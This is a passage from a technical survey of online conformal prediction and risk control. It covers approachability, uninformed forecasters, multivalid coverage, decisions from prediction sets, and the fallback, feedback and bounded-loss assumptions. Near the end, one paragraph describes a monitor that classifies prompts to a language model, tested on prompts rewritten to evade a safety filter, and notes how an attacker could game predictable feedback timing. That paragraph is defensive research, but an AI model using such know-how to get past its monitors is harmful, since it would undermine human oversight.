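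Blackwell's condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If the game is the same in every round and the opponent can answer each action with a loss that exceeds ε by some fixed margin, no procedure can meet the target. So the guarantee itself requires the fallback, not just the summation proof. A player who can hide its random choices from the opponent needs only an expected loss of at most ε, as with the two doors. Blackwell's setting does not cover windows with K above 1, because a robot's momentum carries over from one round to the next.

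The summation proof adds a simple procedure and a faster rate to the general theory. Blackwell's strategy brings the average to within 2L/√T of the target set after T rounds, where L is the greatest possible length of the vector. With L = 1, that is 0.02 after 10,000 rounds. In the worked case, the controller exceeds its target by at most 6/10,000, or 0.0006.

The general theory is more useful when a system has several goals. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (Principato and Stoltz, 2026) describes online prediction sets as a game whose payoff has one entry for misses and another for interval length. Its strategy guarantees coverage on any data and produces shorter intervals when the data are not fully adversarial.

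*Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) proves that an algorithm for either problem can be used to solve the other, with an error that shrinks at the same rate up to a constant factor. The paper turns gradient equilibrium into an approachability problem by taking the negative gradient as the vector and the single point zero as the target. Blackwell's condition is therefore necessary and sufficient for gradient equilibrium, whereas Angelopoulos and colleagues had found only a sufficient condition.

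Abernethy and colleagues had already proved the same kind of equivalence between approachability and low-regret learning, and Perchet did so for calibration in 2013. An algorithm for any of the four problems can therefore be converted into an algorithm for any other. This is consistent with the absolute-value example because the conversion changes the losses that the algorithm receives. Settings with low regret on a given set of losses can still be far from gradient equilibrium on those same losses. Lee and colleagues use the conversion to turn regret methods that perform well over every stretch of rounds into gradient equilibrium methods with the same property.

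### Tests that an uninformed forecaster can pass

If a procedure can meet a requirement on every sequence, it can do so without knowing anything about the world, so meeting the requirement does not show that the procedure has such knowledge.

Suppose that an inspector tests whether a forecaster knows the true probabilities of rain by looking at the forecasts and the weather over a fixed period. A reasonable test should rarely fail someone who announces the true probabilities, so suppose it passes such a person with probability at least 95 per cent, whatever those probabilities are. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can then choose forecasts at random in a way that passes the test with probability at least 95 per cent on every sequence of weather.

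The reasoning is the same as in Hart's proof. A forecaster who knew how the weather was generated could pass the test by announcing the true probabilities, and a minimax theorem turns this into one random strategy that passes however the weather is generated. The result covers every test of this form, so the inspector can't make the forecaster fail by adding requirements, such as calibration on Mondays or after three dry days.

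Sandroni's result can be avoided only by changing the rules of the test. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, note that some tests defeat uninformed forecasters, but only by using predictions that depend on data not yet observed. For instance, the inspector might ask on Monday what the forecast for Wednesday will be if Tuesday is wet and what it will be if Tuesday is dry. An ordinary record of daily forecasts contains only the answer for the weather that occurred on Tuesday.

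Another way is to limit the forecaster's computing power. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) describes a test that reads the sequence of wet and dry days as a code for a large number followed by its prime factors. The test fails a forecaster who gave the correct factors a very low probability once the number was known. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will rarely fail. An uninformed forecaster who could pass on every sequence could also factor large numbers, which is thought to be so hard that many encryption systems rely on its difficulty. Sandroni's uninformed forecaster may therefore need far more computing power than anyone has.

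Finally, the inspector can make an assumption about the data. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, constructed a test for exchangeable data that accepts correct forecasts and that an uninformed forecaster cannot manipulate. The test uses only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that followed.

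## Guarantees for each group of cases and each action

An uninformed forecaster can meet extra requirements such as calibration on Mondays, but these requirements still protect the people affected by Monday's forecasts. A guarantee on the overall average gives no such protection. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 of its first 10,000 crossings after dark and breaches the clearance on half of these, but never breaches it by day. Its overall breach rate is then 500 in 10,000, or 5 per cent, which exactly meets its target.

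The conformal controller would not correct this. A typical run of 20 crossings includes two after dark, one of which ends in a breach and lowers λ by 0.95η. The other 19 each raise λ by 0.05η, which returns it to its starting value.

A robot with different controllers for day and night would do better, because the long-run bound then holds for each period separately. If each controller is allowed 20 extra breaches, as before, the limit for the 1,000 night crossings is 0.05 × 1,000 + 20 = 70 breaches.

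Overlapping groups are harder. A wet night belongs to both the night group and the rain group, but the robot can keep only one margin. It could store a λ for each group, use the lowest λ that applies, and update every λ that applies with the resulting loss. With K = 1 the summation proof still works, because whenever a group's λ is at or below the safe value, the λ in use is too, so the loss cannot push that group's λ any lower.

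This makes the robot more cautious than most groups require. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), Barber, Candès and colleagues similarly compute a prediction set for each group and output the union of those that apply. Bastani and colleagues object that coverage then stays above the target no matter how much data arrive.

### Coverage within groups and thresholds

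Gupta, Jung and colleagues, in *Online Multivalid Learning* (2021), and later Bastani and colleagues aim to hit the target in every overlapping group, on any sequence. Their sets contain all outcomes with an error score up to some threshold, so a larger threshold gives a larger set. With a target of 90 per cent, they distinguish these requirements:

- *Group-conditional coverage*: within each named group, the sets contain the outcome in about 90 per cent of rounds.
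- *Threshold-calibrated coverage*: among the rounds that used a given threshold, the sets contain the outcome about 90 per cent of the time.
- *Multivalid coverage*: the same holds among the rounds that belong to a given group and used a given threshold.

A forecaster can meet a guarantee for each group by mixing full and empty sets within every group. Threshold calibration prevents this because it checks the full sets and the empty sets separately.

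Bastani and colleagues' procedure, MVP ("multivalid prediction"), divides the thresholds into ranges. For every group and range, it records how far the number of covered rounds is above or below target. Suppose that, for the groups the next case belongs to, there are three covered rounds too many in the range just below 0.8 and two too few in the range just above it. MVP then uses a threshold slightly below 0.8 with probability about 0.4 and a threshold of 0.8 with probability about 0.6.

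The two sets are practically identical, so the draw hardly affects whether the set covers the outcome. It only decides which record the result goes into. If the set covers the outcome, the lower range's surplus grows and the upper range's deficit shrinks. The probabilities balance these effects, since 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 × 2. This applies forecast-hedging, which Foster and Hart describe for rain forecasts, to thresholds.

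The proof assumes *smoothness*, meaning that no very short interval of scores has a high probability. Without this condition, an opponent could place the score between the two thresholds, and the coverage requirement could also be impossible to meet. For example, if every score were exactly 0.8, each threshold would cover either always or never, so none could cover 90 per cent of the time. Bastani and colleagues consider the condition mild because a forecaster can enforce it by adding a little random noise to the scores.

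If a group and range contain n of the T rounds, the method of Gupta and colleagues guarantees a gap from the target of at most order √T/n, while MVP guarantees one of at most order 1/√n, ignoring logarithms in both cases. With a million rounds and n = 10,000, these are 10 percentage points and 1 percentage point. But MVP's bound also has a constant factor that grows with the number of groups and ranges. With 20 groups and 40 ranges, this factor exceeds 140, so the proved bound is above 100 percentage points and guarantees nothing at this sample size. Bastani and colleagues believe the large constant comes from their analysis and not from the procedure.

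Their experiments support this to some extent. They forecast the volatility of stock returns over 20 years. The groups were every day, every second day and so on up to every twentieth day, with added noise that differed between groups. MVP reached the target coverage in each group, while adaptive conformal inference (ACI) did not. They then sorted the days by error score, which would reduce the coverage of split conformal prediction to zero. ACI kept the right average coverage by giving the full range of outcomes on most days. MVP's thresholds followed the scores, so its intervals had sensible widths.

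### Swap regret

*Swap regret* compares a forecaster with the best set of replacements for the thresholds it used. Each threshold can have its own replacement, so the comparison is not limited to one fixed threshold.

The forecaster that chose 0.4 and 0.9 when the scores were 0.5 and 1 had an ordinary regret of −75 over 1,000 rounds. Replacing every 0.4 with 0.5 and every 0.9 with 1 would have removed its whole loss of 0.05 per round, so its swap regret was 50.

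Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low swap regret and threshold-calibrated coverage imply each other under a smoothness condition. For example, suppose the coverage target is 90 per cent. Low swap regret means that in the rounds where the forecaster used a threshold of 0.6, no other fixed threshold would have done much better. So 0.6 must be close to the best fixed threshold, which is the 90th percentile of the scores in those rounds. It therefore covers about 90 per cent of those scores, as long as few of them lie between 0.6 and the 90th percentile.

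The condition is that a short interval contains neither too large nor too small a share of the scores from the rounds that used any one threshold. Without this condition, the equivalence fails. Suppose every score is 0.7301 and the forecaster may use only multiples of 0.01 as thresholds. Choosing 0.73 every time gives the lowest possible loss, so the swap regret is zero, but the sets never contain the outcome.

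Likewise, low swap regret in every group is equivalent to multivalid coverage. Forecasters can therefore use existing swap-regret algorithms to get multivalid sets, even when they choose their thresholds after seeing a case's features.

### Adaptive conformal inference with groups

Ramalingam and colleagues also extend ACI to overlapping groups. Their procedure stores one number per group, and the threshold for a case is the sum of the numbers for the groups it belongs to. If the numbers are 0.5 for all crossings, 0.2 for nights and 0.1 for rain, the threshold on a wet night is 0.8. With a step size of 0.01 and a target of 90 per cent, a miss on a wet night raises all three numbers by 0.009 and a hit lowers them by 0.001. After one miss, the threshold is 0.827 for the next wet night and 0.509 for the next dry day.

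The summation argument applies to each group's number separately. If that number starts at zero, the gap between the group's coverage and the target equals the number's final absolute value divided by the product of η and the count of rounds in the group.

In ordinary ACI, the threshold stays within a fixed range, because a threshold above 1 always gives coverage and is then lowered. With several groups, this argument limits only the sum of the groups' numbers, so the number for nights can drift upwards while the one for rain drifts downwards. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that no group's number can exceed a constant times √T. This bound allows a group's total miscoverage, measured in rounds, to grow like √T, whereas in ordinary ACI it stays below a constant.

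For 20 groups, a step size of 1 and a million rounds, the proof limits each group's total miscoverage to about 4,240 rounds. This limit equals 4.2 percentage points for a group with 100,000 rounds, but 85 points for one with 5,000.

They also construct a sequence on which the number grows like √T, but it requires partial membership, in which a case counts as, say, 0.1 of a group member. They conjecture that the numbers stay much smaller when each case is either in a group or out of it. One test used census records of 52,794 people, with the records from California first and those from Pennsylvania second. The procedure set intervals for income in 12 groups defined by race and sex. The group numbers stayed small, and coverage approached the target much faster than with MVP, which had not fully converged for some small groups.

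The step size still has to come from the user. *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) removes that choice.

The theorem for group ACI covers only groups whose membership does not depend on the threshold. It does not cover the group of patients for whom the system recommends surgery, because the recommendation depends on the prediction set, which depends on the threshold.

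### Choosing an action from a prediction set

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, study a decision maker who wants a minimum result that holds with a probability of, say, 95 per cent. They recommend building a prediction set with 95 per cent coverage, then taking the action with the best worst case inside the set. They prove that the best policy for this goal can always take this form, if the designer chooses the sets well.

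One of their applications is the diagnosis of chest X-rays. The following table gives the value of four actions for each true diagnosis. (ChatGPT generated the values, and a hospital could substitute its own.)

| True diagnosis | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

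If the set contains only pneumonia, the rule picks antibiotics, with a guaranteed value of 10. If it contains pneumonia and COVID-19, antibiotics and quarantine could each yield as little as 3, so the rule picks more tests, which yield at least 7. If it contains all four diagnoses, the rule also picks more tests, with a guaranteed value of 4.

The rule ignores what happens when the true outcome lies outside the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, object that a rare catastrophe can dominate the expected loss. They assume that an opponent picks the outcome and has to keep it inside the set with probability at least 1 − ε. The worst expected loss of an action is then

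worst loss inside + ε × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term counts only if it is positive. Suppose that ε = 0.05 and that a bold action has a worst loss of 0.10 inside the set and 1 outside it. Its score is 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.145. A cautious action with worst losses of 0.12 and 0.20 scores 0.124. The rule of Kiyani and colleagues picks the bold action, and that of Wang and Dobriban picks the cautious one.

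Wang and Dobriban prove their rule optimal for sets that have the right coverage for every individual patient, which generally cannot be achieved. In practice they apply it to ordinary conformal sets, whose average coverage requires exchangeable data, and show in experiments that it still helps.

### Errors that fall on one action

A guarantee that holds on average over all patients can fail among those who receive a risky treatment. Suppose the prediction set contains all four diagnoses for 900 of 1,000 patients, and the rule sends them for more tests. For the other 100, the set contains only pneumonia and the rule prescribes antibiotics, but 50 of them have something else. Coverage is the promised 95 per cent, but half of the antibiotic prescriptions are wrong.

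This pattern can arise in practice because the rule prescribes a specialised treatment only when the set leaves out the diagnoses for which that treatment would be bad. A set that wrongly leaves out the true diagnosis can therefore lead the rule to prescribe that treatment.

A similar selection effect arises when the outcome depends on the action, as a patient's recovery depends on the drug. The system then needs a separate prediction set for each action. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) explains that correct coverage for each action separately is not enough, because the system compares the sets before choosing. Suppose there are 20 drugs, each drug's set independently misses the true outcome 5 per cent of the time, and a set that misses always looks the most promising. At least one set misses for 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, of patients, so the chosen drug's set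 misses that often. The paper therefore requires coverage for the chosen action's set.

*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) returns to diagnoses that do not depend on the action. It requires 95 per cent coverage among the patients who receive each recommendation. This is difficult because changing the prediction sets to meet this requirement also changes which patients receive each recommendation.

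The method gives each action its own threshold. It adds a new patient to the calibration data with each possible diagnosis in turn, each time adjusting all the thresholds together until coverage is right for each action. The final set contains every diagnosis that falls within the set given by the thresholds adjusted for that diagnosis.

The theorem states that, for every action, the set contains the true diagnosis with probability at least 1 − ε given that the system recommends that action. It requires exchangeable data and a finite list of actions, so it does not cover arbitrary sequences. The proof also has a gap, because it conditions on the action given by thresholds fitted with the patient's true diagnosis, which the system does not know when it chooses an action. The two actions should usually be the same when there are many calibration cases, because one patient then hardly changes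 the thresholds.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 4,234 chest X-rays with ε = 0.05 and the values in the table above:

| | Zhu and colleagues | Kiyani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions with a highly adverse outcome | 0.35% | 3.99% |
| Average number of diagnoses in the set | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| Patients sent for more tests | 91.3% | 68.4% |
| Patients given no action | 4.9% | 30.9% |
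| Patients given antibiotics | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Patients quarantined | 2.7% | 0% |

The recommendations suggest that Zhu and colleagues' method is excessively cautious, because it sends more than nine patients in ten for further tests, although they argue from the similar set sizes that it is not. Testing everyone would never yield a value below 4, so much of the reduction in bad outcomes could come from testing more people. The method also recommended quarantine, which the older one never did. In a separate test of one rarely recommended action, its coverage was 92.7 per cent, clearly better than the older method's 87.1 per cent but still short of the 95 per cent target.

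### Actions on arbitrary sequences

*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) gives guarantees for each action that hold on arbitrary sequences, including those chosen by an adaptive adversary. The forecaster predicts a list of numbers, such as the probability of each diagnosis or the loss that each action would cause. The user takes the action that would be best if the prediction were correct.

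Full calibration would justify this trust, but it requires correct averages for every possible forecast separately. With probabilities in steps of 10 per cent, there are 286 possible forecasts for four diagnoses and 92,378 for ten. Noarov and colleagues require correct averages only for each event that matters to the user, such as "the forecast leads to antibiotics", so four actions require only four such events.

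For an event that occurs in n rounds, the average prediction differs from the average outcome by order 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. This error depends on the number of events only through its logarithm, so a user can add many groups with little loss of accuracy, although the computing time grows. The forecaster must randomise, and the adversary must choose each outcome without seeing the forecaster's random draw for that round.

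The user has low swap regret if the value of each action is a linear function of the predicted numbers, as expected value is a linear function of probabilities. This means, for example, that in the rounds in which the user chose antibiotics, no other single action would have done noticeably better on average. Low swap regret does not limit the harm, because every alternative may have been just as bad.

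A different decision rule limits each action's long-run average loss. Suppose the forecaster predicts losses, and the system takes an action only if its predicted loss is at most 0.05 and otherwise uses a safe fallback. For any action that the system takes n times, the predictions in those rounds are correct on average, so the realised average loss is at most 0.05 plus an error of order 1/√n. This error shrinks more slowly than the conformal controller's, which is of order 1/T, and the forecaster needs the full outcome after each round, not just the loss of the action taken.

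The method can also produce prediction sets, and Ramalingam and colleagues note that the coverage of these sets can hold separately for each action. Zhu and colleagues require the same property, but here it applies to averages over past rounds. Zhu and colleagues used a version of the method, calibrated once on fixed data, as a comparison in their X-ray test. This version had no coverage guarantee. It recommended no action for 44 per cent of patients and never recommended quarantine.

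### Why the groups cannot shrink to single cases

If features can vary continuously, as blood pressure does, a method that guarantees correct coverage for each individual given all their features, for every distribution, has to give uninformative sets. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) attributes this result to Vovk and colleagues (2005). Barber and colleagues conclude that such coverage is impossible "in any meaningful sense", and they show that even weaker versions are hard to achieve.

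This is because calibration data contain almost no information about very rare kinds of patient. Suppose that one patient in a million has a certain combination of features. The probability that a sample of 1,000 patients includes such a person is at most 0.1 per cent, so the method gives nearly the same sets whether these patients respond normally or in some bizarre way. To cover their outcomes 95 per cent of the time in both cases, its sets for them must include almost any conceivable outcome with a probability of about 95 per cent. A method could do this with the uninformative mix of full and empty sets.

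The obstacle disappears when the features have only a few possible combinations and each occurs often, because every combination can then be its own group. But 20 yes-or-no features already have more than a million combinations, so a million patients would provide about one for each. A guarantee with an error of order 1/√n, where n is the number of patients in the group, is useless when n is 1.

The user therefore has to decide in advance which groups matter. No procedure could protect every group someone might pick afterwards, because one such group is exactly the cases that went wrong. The system must also be able to tell, when it makes a decision, whether the case belongs to a group, so the user can choose patients over 70 as a group but not patients who later turn out to be allergic.

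## The assumptions that remain: a safe fallback, feedback and a bounded loss

Choosing the right groups doesn't help if the guarantee fails to apply to the system in the first place. The long-run bound needs no assumption about how likely any event is, but the argument for it still has premises. For the conformal controller there are three:

1. The decision rules are eventually safe, so the system has a fallback that keeps the average loss over any K rounds at or below ε.
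2. The controller receives the loss of each round before it sets λ for the next one.
3. Every loss is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the harm the user wants to limit.

If these assumptions all hold, the bound from the summation proof applies to the harm itself. The controller relies on assumptions about what its actions do and what its operator can measure, whereas conformal risk control relies on exchangeability, an assumption about probability.

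### A fallback that is safe from every state

A forecaster can always fall back on the set of all outcomes, but whether a fallback action is safe depends on the world. For losses that depend on the distance between agents, Lekeufack and colleagues point to work on reachability analysis, which uses a model of how a machine and the agents around it can move to find the states from which the machine can stay safe. So checking that a fallback is safe may well require a world model, even though the proof of the bound does not.

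The required K depends heavily on the state, as braking shows. Suppose a delivery van slows by 5 metres per second every second and a round lasts a tenth of a second. From 15 metres per second, the van stops in 3 seconds, or 30 rounds. If each of those rounds may bring a loss of 1 and the target is 0.05, K has to be 30/0.05 = 600. From 30 metres per second, K has to be 1,200. On ice, the van may slow by only 1 metre per second every second, so K has to be 3,000 even from 15 metres per second.

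The premise must hold from every state the van can reach, so the designer has to allow for the highest speed and the slipperiest road. If the designer forgets about ice, a bound still holds, but K is 3,000 instead of 600, which allows up to 2,400 extra rounds of loss, or four minutes.

Stopping helps only if a stationary machine is harmless, but in the campus simulation pedestrians sometimes walked into a stopped robot. The robot in the square avoids this problem because each round is a whole crossing and the fallback is not to set out. If each round were a tenth of a second, the fallback would be to stop wherever the robot was, and the teenagers could surround it in the middle of the square and stay there. The robot would then breach the clearance in every round, and no K would be long enough, as when roadworks closed the kerb.

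The designer could count only breaches that happen while the robot is moving. A stationary robot would then have no loss by definition, so the premise would hold, but the bound would no longer cover people who trip over it.

A system can also destroy its own fallback. The trading program that Lekeufack and colleagues simulated holds each position for one hour, so it loses no money by doing nothing in the next hour. Suppose the program could buy something that it cannot sell for a year, which is 1,764 trading hours. Even if it then did nothing, it would still hold the purchase and might lose money in every one of those hours, however low λ was. With a target of 0.05 and a possible loss of 1 in each hour, K would have to be 35,280 hours, or 20 years, and no K would work if the program could never sell.

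The losses begin only after the purchase, so the controller can't use them to prevent it. Until then, hours with low losses raise λ and make such a purchase more likely. The designer therefore has to remove irreversible actions at every setting of λ, which requires knowing beforehand which actions are irreversible.

A fallback whose loss is only somewhat above the target does less damage. Suppose its average loss can reach 0.08 when the target is 0.05. With K = 1, λ then falls by at most 0.03η per round while the system uses the fallback. With this slower fall, the summation argument gives a bound of 0.08 plus the usual term that shrinks with T.

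Lekeufack and colleagues defend the safe-fallback assumption by noting that it is strictly weaker than the K = 1 assumption in earlier proofs. It also concerns only one kind of behaviour. Someone can certify that a robot at the kerb does no harm without knowing how crowds move through the square, whereas a full world model has to be right about every action in every state. Conformal risk control also requires a safe setting.

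This defence is convincing for a machine that can wait somewhere harmless before each decision. It is much less convincing for an aircraft in flight or a car on a motorway, where stopping is dangerous. Tests can't settle whether the claim is true, because it covers everything that could happen, not just what happened in the tests.

### Losses that arrive late

A loss may become known only after a delay. An operator who reviews the robot's video once a week learns of a breach up to a week after it happened.

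Suppose every loss arrives d rounds late and K = 1. In the last round in which λ is above the safe λ before a fall, the controller hasn't yet received the loss of that round or those of the d rounds before it. Each of these d + 1 losses may be 1 and lower λ by up to η, so λ can fall to the safe λ minus (d + 1)η. Losses that arrive after these come from rounds at the fallback and can't lower λ further.

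When round T ends, d losses are still outstanding. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, handle these by letting the updates continue for d imaginary rounds without new decisions. The sum of the updates then includes all T losses, which gives

average loss ≤ ε + ((first λ − safe λ)/η + 1 + d)/T.

For a larger K, the 1 becomes K. Each round of delay adds at most one full loss to the allowance in total, however long the system runs. In the worked case, a delay of 30 rounds raises the allowance from 6 to 36 and the bound after 1,000 rounds from 0.106 to 0.136. Wang and Simeone prove the corresponding result for prediction sets, with delays that may vary from round to round up to a known maximum.

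Figures in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) fit this derivation. With a step size of 0.01, the constant that is divided by the number of rounds grows from about 0.12 to 0.16 when the longest wait rises from one round to five, an increase of one step size for each extra round.

Another approach runs several controllers in turn. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) considers forecasts made τ rounds ahead and updates each setting from the one used τ rounds earlier. If τ is 5, the setting for round 6 depends only on round 1, the setting for round 7 only on round 2, and so on. The procedure is therefore five separate copies of adaptive conformal inference (ACI), each with no delay of its own.

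The proof is simple, but the constant is larger because each copy has to adjust separately from the starting value. With τ = 20, the bound of 181/T for ACI in the stock-market test becomes 3,620/T, which guarantees nothing for the first 3,620 rounds. With the same step size and error scores between 0 and 1, Wang and Simeone's bound for a single shared threshold is 220/T.

None of these bounds shows whether late feedback is still useful for making good sets. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with the *memory length*, the time over which errors stay correlated. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.99, errors 40 rounds apart still have a correlation of about 0.67, whereas a correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.08 after 5 rounds. In simulations with such errors, the ratio of delay to memory length explained the quality of the intervals much better than the delay alone. The ratio explained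 less when the size of the errors persisted rather than their direction.

### Losses that never arrive

Once the algorithm stops receiving loss feedback, λ stays at its last value. An opponent who can cause a loss at that value can then do so in every later round, so the average loss approaches 1. This failure does not appear in the log.

A cautious designer can count every missing loss as 1, except in rounds at the fallback, where the loss is known to be small. The recorded losses are then never below the real ones, so the bound still holds. But missing reports now count towards the target along with real breaches. If the target is 5 per cent and 5 per cent of the reports from crossings go missing, the robot must either avoid nearly all real breaches or spend more time at the kerb.

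Wang and Simeone study a milder problem, in which the system can follow only a limited number of pending outcomes at once, as a hospital can follow up only so many patients. Their method randomly chooses which decisions to follow and gives extra weight to the losses it observes. If it follows one decision in ten, each observed loss counts ten times.

If outcomes take up to d rounds to arrive and the system can follow k of them at a time, the expected average loss is within order (d/T)^(k/(k+1)) of the target. With d = 100 and T = 10,000, and ignoring constants, this bound is 10 percentage points for k = 1 and 2.5 for k = 4, compared with 1 point if the system can follow every outcome.

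They tested the method on medical images. The loss was the share of tumour pixels missed, the target was 10 per cent, and the average delay was 32 rounds. A simpler scheme that followed only the latest image missed nearly all the tumour pixels throughout, because under the simulated delays only about one result in 100,000 comes back within the same round. The random scheme's loss moved towards the target, and moved faster when the scheme could follow more images.

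The weighting is valid because the system itself decides at random which losses to observe. It would not correct for missing accident reports if people with worse injuries were less likely to report.

### Labels that are partly hidden or cost something

Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, study a forecaster that sees the true label only if its prediction set contains it. Otherwise, the forecaster learns only that the set missed. A user gives this kind of feedback by picking the right answer from a list or reporting that it isn't there.

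Such feedback is enough for the controller, which needs only the loss of the action taken. It is a problem for methods that compare thresholds, because after a miss the forecaster can't tell how much larger the set should have been. Yang and colleagues use a bandit algorithm that chooses from a grid of thresholds. After a miss, the algorithm also records a miss for every smaller set. The guarantee holds with high probability, even against an adaptive adversary.

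Their bound on the miss rate does not limit how far the rate exceeds the target, because one term in the bound, written out in full, equals that excess.

Low regret does limit the miss rate, by a more direct argument. For a target of 15 per cent, the loss is about 0.87 for a miss and 0.28 for a hit, apart from a term for the size of the set that shrinks over time. The set of all labels never misses, so a forecaster whose loss is nearly as low must also miss rarely. But this limit becomes useful only after many rounds. With 200 thresholds and 50,000 rounds, the largest explicit term in the regret bound alone allows a miss rate of about 60 per cent. In a test of that size on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the miss rate approached the target even when the scores drifted. The sets were larger than those of MVP, which received every label.

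*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) goes further by making the system choose in each round between outputting a prediction set and asking for the true label. The system therefore never finds out whether a set it output was right. One intended use is a cheap monitor that classifies prompts to a language model as safe or risky and can refer a prompt to a human instead.

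Their method asks at random, with the same probability in every round. Each answer shows what every threshold on a grid would have done, and the method weights it by one over the probability of asking. It then favours thresholds whose sets usually contain the label and are small. If m is the number of thresholds and the method asks in a fraction 1/T^(1/3) of the rounds, the expected coverage is at least

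β − (2√(ln m) + 1)/T^(1/3),

where the user chooses β, and a round spent asking counts as a miss. With 32 thresholds, the shortfall below β is at most 25 percentage points after 6,404 rounds. Bringing it down to 1 point takes more than 100 million rounds.

The adversary may know the method and the classifier, but it has to fix the whole sequence in advance. The requests for feedback must be randomly timed, because an attacker who knew that they fell on every twentieth prompt could put harmless prompts in those positions.

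Skalse and colleagues tested the method on 6,404 prompts rewritten to evade a safety filter. Their classifier sorts prompts into 14 classes, one for safe prompts and 13 for kinds of risk. Its accuracy was 79 per cent on ordinary prompts and 59 per cent on the rewritten ones. With β = 0.75 and 64 thresholds, coverage was 72 per cent and the sets contained three classes on average. The method used about 5 per cent of the labels. ACI, which used every label, produced modestly smaller sets for the same coverage.

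| What the system learns | Data | Kind of bound | Rate at which the gap shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every loss at once | adaptive adversary | certain | 1/T |
| Every loss, up to d rounds late | adaptive adversary | certain | d/T |
| At most k pending losses at a time | arbitrary sequence | in expectation | (d/T)^(k/(k+1)) |
| Every miss, but the label only after a hit | adaptive adversary | with high probability | 1/√T |
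| A label only in place of a prediction | sequence fixed in advance | in expectation | 1/T^(1/3) |

### What the loss measures

Losses need an upper limit because without one, a single loss could exceed any allowance. If losses can be as high as B instead of 1, the allowance becomes (first λ − safe λ)/η + KB. In the worked case, raising the limit from 1 to 100 raises the allowance from 6 to 105.

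Lekeufack and colleagues meet the requirement for bounded losses by clipping, which means recording any loss above a cap as the cap itself. If a trading program has a cap of 1 per cent of its capital per hour, a 10 per cent loss in one hour counts as 1 per cent. The risk bound applies only to the clipped losses, so severe but rare losses need separate treatment.

The recorded loss must also be correct. Suppose that the controller receives a report in place of the true harm. The summation proof then limits the average report, as long as reports from the fallback also average at most ε. To get from reports to harm, we have to add the difference:

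average harm ≤ ε + ((first λ − safe λ)/η + K)/T + average of (harm − report).

The last term does not shrink with T, and no step size reduces it. If the robot's camera misses two breaches in five, a reported breach rate of 5 per cent means a true rate of 0.05/0.6, or 8.3 per cent. The bound holds against an opponent who chooses what happens in the square, but not against one who also controls the reported losses. Such an opponent could report a loss of 0 every time, and λ would keep rising indefinitely.

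False alarms make the robot too cautious. If the camera reports a breach on 3 per cent of clean crossings, a reported rate of 5 per cent corresponds to a true rate of only 2.1 per cent. If the camera raises false alarms in 6 per cent of all rounds, including those the robot spends at the kerb, the fallback's reported loss exceeds the target. λ then falls without limit, and the robot stops crossing permanently.

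Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, analyse such errors for prediction sets. Their bound on the gap between the miss rate and the target includes the difference between the numbers of false misses and false hits, divided by T, so the two kinds of error cancel only if there are equally many of each.

Even random errors in the feedback usually bias the reported miss rate. If the target is a miss rate of 10 per cent, hits are about nine times as common as misses, so most errors report a hit as a miss. When each report is wrong with probability 0.05, the reported rate reaches 10 per cent at a true rate of only 5.6 per cent. When 10 per cent of reports are wrong, the true rate has to be zero for the reported rate to meet the target. In tests on 10,000 images from 100 classes, Wang and colleagues found that coverage rose above the target and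 the sets grew as errors became more frequent.

They propose two remedies. The first, filtering, ignores any report about a set that contains every possible outcome or none, because no report is needed to tell whether such a set contains the true outcome. This stops false reports from driving the threshold further out of range.

The second, active compensation, adds test rounds in which the forecaster outputs full and empty sets. The correct report for these sets is known in advance, so the forecaster can measure how often the reports are wrong and then correct for the errors. If the errors are random and independent and occur with probability below one half, the remaining gap tends to zero as the number of test rounds grows.

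A robot can use rounds at the kerb to measure the rate of false alarms, but measuring how many breaches the camera misses is impractical because the robot would have to breach the clearance on purpose. An operator could stage these breaches with dummies, if the camera reacts to dummies as it does to people.

### When caution does not reduce the loss

A robot whose cautious detours cause breaches still meets the long-run bound, but may do so in a useless way. Suppose that ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, and that the robot breaches the clearance on every crossing with λ between 0 and 1, where it moves slowly through the crowd, and on none with λ between 1 and 2.

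If λ starts at 0.5, six breaches take it to −0.07. The robot waits at the kerb until λ is just above 0, then sets out and breaches the clearance again. From then on, it repeatedly waits for 19 rounds and breaches the clearance in the twentieth. Its average loss tends to 5 per cent, as the theorem guarantees, but every crossing breaches the clearance. A setting of 1.5 would have been harmless, but the controller never reaches it.

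An operator with calibration data could find that setting by comparing the losses at all values of λ. But because the loss does not rise with λ, conformal risk control then requires the stability condition of Angelopoulos. The condition is defined on n + 1 cases. For each case, we calibrate on the other n and record the loss on the case left out. The algorithm is *β-stable*, where β is an error margin, if the expected average of these losses is at most β above the expected average loss of a reference rule that uses all n + 1 cases.

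Because the cases are exchangeable, the expected average loss over the removed cases equals the expected loss on a new case. So if the reference rule's expected loss is at most ε − β, the expected loss on the new case is at most ε.

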